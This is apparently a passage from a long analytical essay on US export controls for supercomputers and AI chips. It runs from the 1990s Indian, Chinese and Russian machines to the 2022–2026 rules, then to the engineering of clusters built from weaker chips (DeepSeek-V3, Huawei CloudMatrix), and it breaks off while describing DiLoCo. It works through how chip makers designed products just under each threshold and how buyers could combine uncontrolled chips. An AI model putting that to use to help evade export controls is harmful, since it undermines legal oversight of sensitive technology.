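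Prestige was also a motive. In a letter held by the National Security Archive, an Indian leader thanked Washington for licensing the supercomputer and said it had acquired "a special symbolic status". When C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, Business Standard's *Supercomputer Unveiled* said India had joined a "select league of nations". A government that values a supercomputer as a symbol may want to build one even if it can buy one.

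Bhatkar had also promised that the whole programme would cost less than a Cray Y-MP with its site and installation. Down To Earth put the cost of developing PARAM at 370 million rupees and the price of an advanced Cray at up to 300 million. But India also got an institution with 200 scientists and engineers for that money, and a design it could sell. By 1993 C-DAC had sold 20 PARAMs in India and four abroad, including two to a Russian institute.

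### Overtaken by ordinary servers

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues compared the best Russian, Chinese and Indian computers with Western ones whose export nobody could control. Some of the home-built machines had once been faster, but none still were. Engineers in these countries had made up for slow processors by using many of them, and by 1995 every Western workstation maker was doing the same with better processors.

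The PARAM 8600 shows how large the gap had become. If its 64 processors were equally fast, the CTP formula would give it about 1,000 Mtops, at most a quarter of the study's lower bound of 4,000–5,000. In the next generation, according to Patnaik's survey, a 16-processor PARAM 9000 had a peak of 0.96 gigaflops, compared with 5.76 for a 16-processor Silicon Graphics Power Challenge.

The study predicted that foreign builders would keep lagging by months or years, partly because chip makers gave early technical information to their biggest customers. It also predicted that domestically built machines would stop making financial sense as Western servers got cheaper, although governments might keep paying for them to learn.

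In 1998, GAO also judged the home-built machines to be limited. Its figure of about 2,000 Mtops for India came from Energy Department officials, whom India had not allowed to test a PARAM. The officials were probably describing a model older than the PARAM 10000, which had a theoretical rating many times higher.

Meanwhile, India had gone back to buying American computers. Patnaik's equipment list for the Indian Institute of Science includes a Power Challenge, one of the shared-memory machines that Goodman and colleagues considered hard to control. According to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), American officials said Digital Equipment Corporation had shipped the institute a supercomputer in 1996. The institute had lost its Cray in 1992, so the refusal delayed its purchase of a powerful American machine by a few years.

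The weather centre also kept buying abroad, acquiring new Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017 and IBM machines in between. Cray kept selling to India despite the competitor its official had complained about in 1993. By 2019 it had built four of the country's five fastest computers, according to a list in Kuvelkar's presentation. C-DAC's best entry, the PARAM Yuva II, was seventh and had about a tenth of the leader's speed.

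### China and Russia before 2000

China's programme was older than India's. In 1978, two years after the first Cray-1, engineers at a military university in Changsha set out to build a similar vector machine. The result, Galaxy-I (Yinhe-I in Chinese), passed its state tests in 1983 at 100 million instructions per second. Galaxy-II followed in 1992, with four vector processors and a speed of 400 Mflops.

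China had a reason to build its own high-performance computers because export controls kept it from importing the advanced systems it wanted. But Goodman and colleagues found little sign of a concentrated effort to do so. The government put most of its money into products that Chinese companies could export, and it supported high-performance computing piecemeal, usually as basic research. At least a dozen institutes had projects, many of them based on transputers and other Western chips.

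China put its own Galaxy supercomputers to practical use, but their users also wanted Western computers when they could get them. Patnaik reports that the national weather bureau in Beijing had both a Galaxy-II and a two-processor Cray Y-MP, and that the state oil company processed seismic data on a Galaxy-I and an IBM mainframe.

A second line of Chinese supercomputers, Dawning, came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the 1990s. GAO reported that both Dawning and the newer Galaxy machines used American technology, and that their performance was believed to start at about 2,500 Mtops. China claimed 13,000 Mtops for its latest Galaxy, but American officials had not confirmed the figure. After the United States loosened its export rules in 1996, Chinese buyers could import machines of this class, and may have received about 600 within three years.

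Refusal alone was not enough to create a strong industry in Russia, which had faced stricter controls for longer than India or China. Soviet engineers had worked on multiprocessor computers since the early 1960s and tried many designs to compensate for poor chips. In the early 1990s Russian factories could reliably put about 30,000 transistors on a chip, while Western ones could manage more than a million. The most powerful Soviet machine in series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 Mflops.

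The programme collapsed when military and state funding ran out. Builders completed four units of a faster machine, the MKP, in the early 1990s, then stopped because they had no paying customers. The head of the Elbrus project went to work under contract for Sun Microsystems. One American official told GAO in 1998 that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 Mtops.

### Tianhe and the Intel refusal

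China kept funding supercomputer development, and its machines improved enormously after 2000, at first mainly with American processors. The speeds below from 2004 on are Linpack results from the Top500 list.

| Year | Machine | Main processors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Galaxy-I | Custom vector design | 100 million instructions per second |
| 1992 | Galaxy-II | Custom vector design | 400 Mflops |
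| 2004 | Dawning 4000A | AMD | 8.1 teraflops |
| 2010 | Tianhe-1A | Intel and Nvidia | 2.6 petaflops |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2 | Intel | 33.9 petaflops |
| 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | Chinese | 93.0 petaflops |
| 2018 | Tianhe-2A | Intel and Chinese | 61.4 petaflops |

Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 each became the fastest computer on the TOP500 list. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which had also built the Galaxy computers, made both by combining thousands of commercial processors with an interconnect of its own design. Tianhe-2 contained 80,000 Intel chips. India had used the same approach for PARAM, but China had far more money to spend on it.

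Until 2015, the United States had mostly restricted finished computers and left ordinary processors available. That year it refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. In February the Commerce Department also put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its list of restricted buyers, because it believed Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 were being used for work related to nuclear explosives.

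The university had planned to bring Tianhe-2 to about 100 petaflops in 2015. After the refusal, it kept its existing Intel main processors and replaced the Intel accelerators, which did most of the arithmetic, with a Chinese design called Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared on the Top500 list in June 2018. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the upgrade by up to three years, but did not prevent it.

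The refusal probably didn't prompt work on the Chinese accelerator either. The university presented the design publicly in July 2015, only a few months after the refusal became known, and engineers generally need years to develop such a chip. The refusal did guarantee a use for the chip and give the government a strong argument for paying for more.

### Sunway TaihuLight and after

In June 2016, little more than a year after the refusal, China took first place with a machine that used no American processors. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, had 40,960 Chinese SW26010 processors with 260 cores each. Many commentators saw it as proof that the refusal had backfired.

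The 2015 decision came too late to explain TaihuLight. An earlier Sunway computer had already used Chinese processors of the same family in 2011 and reached about 0.8 petaflops. The Chinese government had been paying for domestic processors since the early 2000s, when it could still buy American ones, though fear of a future embargo may well have been among its reasons.

TaihuLight's Chinese processors could do a great deal of arithmetic but were slow to get data from memory. The machine reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, about three quarters of its theoretical peak. On HPCG, a benchmark in which processors must move a lot of data for each calculation, it reached only 0.37 petaflops, or 0.3 per cent of peak. Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips, reached 0.58 petaflops on HPCG, although its Linpack speed was only about a third of TaihuLight's.

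Skilled programmers could partly work around this. A Chinese team won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize for simulating the atmosphere on TaihuLight at nearly 8 petaflops. That was about 6 per cent of the machine's peak, but far more than the HPCG result suggested. Early clusters had been unable to handle this kind of problem.

In November 2019, according to Kuvelkar's summary of the Top500, TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A ranked third and fourth in the world, behind two American machines. China had 227 computers on the list and the United States 118. These counts are a better measure of how many large commercial systems China had installed than of its scientific computing, since the list accepts any machine that runs Linpack fast enough.

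The Top500 list then became a poor guide to China's best machines because Chinese centres largely stopped submitting new ones. By late 2024 the country had only about 60 entries. In 2021 China was reported to have two computers capable of an exaflops, or 1,000 petaflops: a new Sunway machine, often called OceanLight, and Tianhe-3. Neither had an official Top500 result through 2025. The United States restricted seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021, which gave the centres another reason not to disclose their machines and suppliers.

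The best public evidence of OceanLight's performance comes from a Chinese team that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a quantum circuit on it. The team reported a sustained 1.2 exaflops using 32-bit numbers. This can't be compared directly with a Top500 score, which is measured with Linpack and requires 64-bit arithmetic. But the result shows that, six years after the Intel refusal, Chinese engineers could build a computer in the same class as the fastest American ones and run a demanding program on it. It leaves open what the machine cost, how many of its processors Chinese factories could make, and how well it handled work that depends on fast memory.

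## Rule texts: how current AI chip limits deal with aggregation

In 2015 the United States refused Intel a licence to keep its chips out of one Chinese supercomputer. In October 2022 it began to restrict sales of fast chips to anyone in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets limits per chip and justifies them by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

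A limit on single chips raises the clustering problem because developers divide the arithmetic of training a large AI model among thousands of chips, which exchange results at every step. The bureau has rewritten its limits several times since 2022, partly to deal with this problem.

### The 2022 test and the chips made to pass it

Under the 2022 rule, an exporter needed a licence for a chip that reached both of these levels:

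- It could exchange 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out its links to ordinary memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to 4,800. A chip could get there with 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

Officials seem to have based the limits on the A100, then a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 624 by 8 gives 4,992. Its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

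The bandwidth test was aimed at aggregation. In 2000, officials thought it hopeless to control ordinary network equipment, but the links between AI chips are more practical to control because the fastest ones are built into the chip and its designer sets their speed.

The rule applied only to chips that reached both the processing and bandwidth thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by lowering either one. Nvidia lowered the bandwidth, and within about a month it was offering China the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 and scored 15,832 on the processing test, more than three times the limit. Chinese buyers therefore didn't need extra chips to make up for slower processing, though communication between chips was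 slower.

### Performance density

The bureau tried again in October 2023. It had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new version has no bandwidth test, so the A800 and H800 came under control. (Confusingly, the bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the bandwidth test. The new text for advanced chips doesn't contain one, and the law firm Baker McKenzie and the National Law Review both describe it as removed.)

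If the rule had limited only processing performance, a designer could easily have gotten around it by splitting a fast chip design into four smaller chips, each just under the limit of 4,800, and selling them together. The bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which it said would stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

Both measures come from the chip's specifications. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is

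$$TPP = \sum_i 2 \times M_i \times b_i$$

where *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps that a processing unit on the chip can perform, in trillions per second, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations. In practice, one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, and use whichever bit length gives the highest result. Performance density is

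$$PD = \frac{TPP}{A}$$

where *A* is the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits. Only circuits with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. Without that condition, a designer could have lowered the density cheaply by attaching a large piece of old-fashioned silicon that did nothing.

For chips intended for data centres, the two measures combine as follows.

| TPP | Exporter must notify the bureau | Exporter needs a licence |
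|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Never | Never |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Density of 3.2 or more | Density of 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Density of 1.6 or more | Density of 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | Always |

Exporters had to notify the bureau of sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and the bureau had 25 days to object. The figure of 5.92 is the density of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 on 811 square millimetres, close to the area of the largest chip a factory can print in one piece.

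Nvidia again designed chips to fit. The table applies the formulas to its published speeds and to the usual figures for chip area.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 |

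The last three are the models Nvidia prepared for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 is just below a TPP of 2,400, the L20 just below a density of 3.2, and the L2 just below a TPP of 1,600. None of them required even a notification.

### How many small chips make a large one

The table shows the effect of density by counting how many uncontrolled chips have the same total TPP as one H100. The count simply adds the chips' TPP, so it ignores the performance a cluster loses to communication. It assumes that a designer can match the H100's density but not exceed it.

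| Chip just under the limit | TPP | Area per chip (mm²) | Chips needed | Total area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no density test | 4,799 | 247 | 4 | 987 |
| TPP under 4,800, density under 1.6 | 4,799 | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 |
| TPP under 2,400, density under 3.2 | 2,399 | 750 | 7 | 5,250 |
| TPP under 1,600, any density | 1,599 | 82 | 10 | 822 |

Without the density test, four small chips could replace an H100 using only slightly more silicon. With the test, each of the four would have to cover 3,000 square millimetres, several times what fits on a single piece of silicon. A buyer who uses seven chips instead, which is also the number of H20s needed to replace an H100, pays for more than six times as much silicon as the H100 contains.

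The bottom row shows the remaining gap. The density test doesn't apply to chips below 1,600, so ten small, efficient chips can match an H100 with about the same amount of silicon, although they would need ten packages, ten sets of memory and many more connections. The bureau's word "prevents" is therefore too strong, at least on paper. The test raised the number of efficient chips needed from four to ten, and larger uncontrolled chips use silicon inefficiently.

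The rule also left a gap for gaming cards. It exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density, if the maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded the limit at about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,700. Four of these have a higher combined TPP than one H100, but they lack the fast direct links of data-centre chips, which makes them much less attractive for training large models.

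### From finished computers to components

Like the Mtops ratings of the 1990s, TPP describes a theoretical peak that an exporter can calculate without running a program. Neither measure accounts for memory. The 2023 rule bases TPP on the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

Officials stopped counting operations on short numbers in 2006. AI programs rely on these operations, however, and TPP counts them in proportion to the numbers' length.

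The more important change is that TPP rates only a single chip, adding up everything on it at full value, whereas Mtops rated a finished computer, with a discount for each extra processor. A computer now requires a licence if any chip inside it does. One commenter wanted an exception for civilian machines with only one such chip, but the Bureau of Industry and Security refused because buyers could then have obtained controlled chips by buying them inside computers.

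A server with eight H20 chips has a total TPP of 18,944, more than that of an H100. The discounts in the old CTP formula would reduce the total to 14,800, still about three times the limit for a single chip. Yet under the 2023 rule, the server's TPP did not trigger a licence requirement, because no individual chip's TPP did. In the 1990s, officials would have rated such a server as a single machine. Buyers then had to connect separate computers themselves to get around the limit, but by 2024 the manufacturer could connect the chips for them.

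The older limit on complete computers still exists. It uses Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure adopted in 2006 that the bureau described in 2023 as the one that covers performance "across multiple chips". By then the limit was 70 weighted teraflops, 93 times its original level. But the measure counts only 64-bit arithmetic, and an H20 can do very little of that. The control list also still covers equipment for linking computers at high speed and, as in 2001, exempts the controllers that connect a computer to a network.

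### Limits on the size of a system

The 2022 rule did include one limit that could not be avoided by combining small chips. Exporters need a licence for a wide range of chips and computers, including many that are otherwise uncontrolled, if they know the items will go into a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is room for 400 ordinary racks placed side by side.

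This closes the loophole that protected clusters in the 1990s, when exporters did not add up the performance of computers connected by a local network. The bureau confirmed in 2023 that racks joined by ordinary Ethernet can count as a supercomputer, but computers linked over long distances through the internet do not.

The definition fits scientific computing better than AI. H800s reach 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic at 2,986 chips, with a total TPP of 47 million. H20s reach it at 4,546 chips, with a total TPP of 11 million. An H800 system can therefore have more than four times as much AI arithmetic as an H20 system before it reaches the same legal threshold. A chip designer could widen the difference by leaving out 32-bit circuits, which AI training needs less and less. A buyer might also split a system between two halls so that neither holds 100 petaflops, although the bureau could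 well treat them as one.

The bigger difficulty is what exporters can be expected to know. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese computing centre below the limit could quietly add parts from other suppliers until it was above, the same upgrade problem that the Silicon Graphics servers had posed. The bureau replied that it did not expect exporters to collect statements from every computer user in China, but that they had to consider the information that reached them in the normal course of business. It would also keep naming organisations known to run supercomputers. In 2022 the bureau had estimated that the new chip limits would lead to 1,600 licence applications a year and the end-use rule to only five. The low figure may only mean that few companies would bother to apply, because the bureau intended to refuse most applications.

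The limit also stays fixed as chips improve. Reaching 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic takes about 5,100 A100s, but only about 1,500 H100s. By 2023 the bureau was asking whether its definition would cover more and more commercial data centres.

At the same time it asked for comments on a technical way to cap the size of a cluster. A manufacturer would sell a set of up to, say, 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with each other, but data could enter or leave the set at no more than one gigabyte per second. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key in tamperproof circuitry and use it to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. Such a set would be exempt from the chip limits.

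A set of 256 H100s would have a TPP of about 4 million, enough for small and medium-sized models. Suppose a developer joined several sets to train a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes. Sending one full round of updates between them would take 200 seconds at one gigabyte per second, compared with 0.2 seconds at the H100's normal 900. This proposal addressed clustering most directly, because it limited the connections between groups of chips rather than the chips themselves. It also depended on tamper-proof hardware, and the bureau asked how long that would take to bring to market and what it would cost.

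### Counting chips by country

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which limited total chip exports directly. The rule required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, but it left close allies largely free to buy them and kept China shut out. Most other countries each got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s or 158,000 A100s.

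Under this kind of allocation, a buyer gains nothing by choosing slower controlled chips, because every unit of TPP counts the same. But the per-chip limit still determined which chips counted. H20s were below it, so a country could have bought any number of them without using any of its allocation.

Small orders by many companies were another way around the national limit. Each company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without its orders counting toward the national total. Thirty companies ordering the maximum would together have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than their country's three-year allocation.

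The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to comply, so it was never really tested. In November 2026 the bureau returned to a threshold for total computing performance, but in a narrower rule on remote access by Chinese companies to data centres abroad. The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the licence requirement as applying to "advanced computing items", so a data centre filled with chips below the per-chip limits may well fall outside it.

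### Memory bandwidth and the H20

The H20 exposed a weakness in TPP that the critics of Mtops would have recognised. It takes seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, but a single H20 has more memory bandwidth than an H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a finished AI model, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory repeatedly to answer questions.

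In December 2024, the American government began to control the fast memory that Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that officials now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This restored bandwidth to the controls eighteen months after the bureau had removed it, but through a letter to Nvidia rather than a public formula.

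In the summer, the government agreed to license the H20 after all, in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. JD Supra reports that on 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's much faster H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25 per cent fee.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case instead of refusing nearly all of them. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

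| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 (Nvidia's next generation) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The new levels are just above the MI325X, much as the 2022 limits were close to the A100. The administration seems to have based the new levels on the products it wanted to allow. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

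The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so a Chinese buyer with a licence now needs one chip where they previously had to aggregate seven H20s. Density no longer matters for these sales, and exporters only have to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth.

Half of a B200, which consists of two large pieces of silicon, would have a TPP of about 18,000 and could meet both limits. But the bureau had learned from the H800 and the H20, and it restricted the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a designer can't make a new chip to fit. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples of the chips before they leave the country.

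### The 50 per cent cap

The January rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

This limits quantity, but only loosely. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China could receive 200,000, with a total TPP of about 3.2 billion, four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a typical country over three years. The cap rises with every sale to an American customer. It also applies per product, so China could buy H200s up to one cap and MI325Xs up to another.

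It is unclear whether the cap would ever matter. On 13 January, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. The bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

### What a per-chip limit bounds

A limit on single chips sets the smallest number of chips that a buyer needs for a given total. If the best available chip has a TPP of *P* and the buyer wants a total of *T*, the number is

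$$N \geq \frac{T}{P}$$

To match 10,000 H100s on paper, a buyer limited to H20s needs about 66,900 of them. The limit therefore makes a large system more expensive, and the buyer has to house, power and connect many more chips. The actual extra cost depends on how well the chips work together. The inequality does not limit *N*, so a government that restricts only *P* makes a high *T* more expensive but does not cap it.

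The limit is weaker still against a buyer who can wait. Training a particular model takes a roughly fixed number of operations, so a buyer who can't afford 66,900 chips can run half as many for twice as long. The navy in the 1995 study had the same choice, because it could wait two weeks for its results.

A per-chip limit is most effective where there is no room for more chips or no time to wait. A drone that can carry and power only one processor is limited to the performance of the best available chip, unless it has a reliable radio link to a warehouse full of H20s. Goodman and colleagues found the same for airborne radar. The opposite is true of the large AI models that the bureau named as its main concern in 2023, which developers train in buildings with space for thousands of chips.

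Only a limit on totals can bound *T*. To apply one, the government has to know how many chips each buyer already has, including chips below the per-chip limit that nobody had to report.

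## Engineering measurements: what it costs to replace strong AI chips with many weaker ones

Replacing one H100 takes more than the seven H20s that match it on paper, because the chips lose time exchanging data. The time lost depends on the links between chips and on how engineers divide the work.

### Four ways to divide a model

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how each parameter should change to predict that text better, and adjust the parameters. The calculated changes are called the gradient, which has one number for every parameter. Engineers combine several ways of dividing this work among the chips.

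In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and trains it on different text. The groups average their gradients once per step so the copies stay identical.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers, the stages of calculation that text passes through in order, and sends its results to the group with the next layers. Little data moves between groups, but the later groups are idle at the start of a step and the earlier ones are idle at the end.

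In tensor parallelism, several chips split the arithmetic of each layer. Several times per layer, they have to combine their partial results before any of them can continue.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) goes to only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so the chips send tokens back and forth in every layer.

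*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states that ordinary networks between servers handle data and pipeline parallelism well. Tensor and expert parallelism need frequent, small, fast exchanges, so many developers keep them inside one server.

### One model on fast and slow links

A hypothetical model has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. Tensor parallelism splits each copy of the model across a group of eight chips, and data parallelism trains many such groups together. Each group processes 65,536 tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the calculation for each step takes 8.6 seconds.

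At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 140 gigabytes. Each chip handles an eighth of it, and the usual averaging method requires each chip to send about twice its share, or 35 gigabytes.

Tensor parallelism requires chips to send much more data. If the model represents each token by 8,192 numbers, the results for the whole batch take up 1.07 gigabytes. The eight chips combine results of this size four times per layer, and each chip sends 1.75 times that amount each time. Over 80 layers, each chip sends about 600 gigabytes, 17 times as much as for the gradient.

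The table shows how long each exchange takes. It also shows the share of time left for calculation, assuming the chips make no other exchanges and cannot calculate during this one. Speeds are one-way, so they are half the two-way figures in the export rules.

| Link | Speed per chip (GB/s) | Gradient exchange (seconds) | Time spent calculating | Tensor exchange (seconds) | Time spent calculating |
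|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an H100 server | 450 | 0.08 | 99% | 1.3 | 87% |
| Inside an H800 server | 200 | 0.2 | 98% | 3.0 | 74% |
| Fast network between servers | 50 | 0.7 | 92% | 12 | 42% |
| Network 100 times slower | 0.5 | 70 | 11% | 1,200 | Under 1% |

Slower links therefore affect tensor parallelism most. The H800's reduced links barely slow data parallelism but noticeably slow tensor parallelism. Pipeline parallelism is the least sensitive, since passing results forward and corrections back transfers only about two gigabytes per step at each boundary between groups.

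Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips training a model update each other several times a second. In this example, the eight chips combine results at least 320 times in a step of about ten seconds. The early PC clusters had difficulty with weather models for the same reason.

### DeepSeek-V3 on the H800

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers described the work in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and gave more detail on the hardware in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

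V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The engineers avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's links made it inefficient. Instead, they used 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Exchanging data then took about as long as calculating, so doing one after the other would have halved the chips' speed.

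The engineers recovered most of this time by having each chip process one piece of the batch while exchanging data for another. Their schedule, DualPipe, feeds text into the pipeline from both ends. It uses extra memory because each chip must keep two copies of its share of the parameters.

The engineers also changed the model to suit the network. Each token goes to eight experts, located on at most four of the eight servers. A chip sends the token to each of those servers only once, at up to 50 gigabytes per second, and faster links inside the server carry it to the right chips. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers halved that part of the traffic.

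Moving the data still used processing power. The engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800, about 15 per cent, for communication and wrote custom low-level code for them.

The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days. According to Zhao and colleagues, a training step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when chips were idle while the pipeline filled or emptied. The chips achieved 39 to 44 per cent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the operations. These percentages somewhat overstate how efficiently the run used the chips, because the chips did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which their peak speed is twice as high.

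DeepSeek estimated the cost of training at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This estimate excludes earlier research and test runs, which included most of the engineering that made the result possible.

V3 was competitive with the best models of its time, so the run is strong evidence that good engineers can train a leading model despite slower links. It is weaker evidence of how much of a handicap the slower links were, because DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s and because much of its difficulty was with traffic between servers, where it used 400-gigabit network cards of the kind common in H100 servers. The run also provides little evidence about replacing strong processors with weak ones, since the H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100.

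### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, is a better test of that. It connects 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip of the same period. The closest Nvidia product was the GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell chips. The memory and speed figures below are theoretical.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
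|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip, one way (GB/s) | 400 | 900 | 0.4 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

The power figures, from Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, imply that Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate 2.5 times in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Matching the speed of the Nvidia rack would take about 230 Ascends and 335 kilowatts.

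The system's main strength is its network. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report that chips in different servers can exchange data less than 3 per cent slower than chips in the same server. Engineers can therefore use tensor and expert parallelism across all 384 chips. Each Ascend has slower links than a Blackwell but also computes more slowly, so it has 512 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth per petaflop, compared with the Blackwell's 360.

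Huawei therefore avoided much of the usual performance loss from slow links, but needed extra equipment to do so. Four of the 16 racks contain only switches, and Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, which turn electrical signals into light and back. They write that Nvidia designed a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

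### From 384 chips to 8,192

Huawei's next systems are much larger. In a September speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), Huawei's Eric Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for the end of 2026. It has up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, takes up 1,000 square metres and has a peak of 8 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei gives each 64-chip cabinet a 100-kilowatt power supply, so the 128 cabinets that hold chips could draw up to 12.8 megawatts.

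The Atlas 960, planned for 2027, has 15,488 chips. Xu gave its 4-bit speed as 60 exaflops. A year later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gave a figure of up to 120 exaflops for a system of that size.

It takes about 17 Huawei chips to match one Nvidia package. Xu boasted that the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's next rack and 6.7 times the computing power. Those figures imply a ratio of 8.5, but Xu counted the two pieces of silicon in each Nvidia package as separate chips. The difference in floor space is even larger. Peddie notes in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super* that Huawei's 160 cabinets provide 16 exaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, while five Nvidia racks provide 18.

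The larger network is also less uniform. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains that Huawei cannot connect every one of thousands of chips to all the others at full speed at once. The Atlas 950 groups 64 chips into a rack and 16 racks into a pod, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Each chip can send one terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant pod must pass through shared links that may be congested.

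Huawei has not published the speed of those shared links, so outsiders cannot calculate how well the whole system would work on a single problem. It will perform best when programmers can keep the heaviest data exchanges within a rack or pod. Nvidia's systems reach a similar limit at a much smaller scale, since a Blackwell's connection drops from 900 to 100 gigabytes per second outside its rack of 72. But data needs to cross that boundary less often, because each rack does more of the computation.

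### Training between distant sites

Some researchers have tried to make the chips communicate less instead of giving them better links. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. It replaces ordinary data parallelism between "islands", which are groups of chips with good internal links and poor links to each other:

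1. Each island starts with the same model and trains its copy on different text for many steps, without contacting the others.
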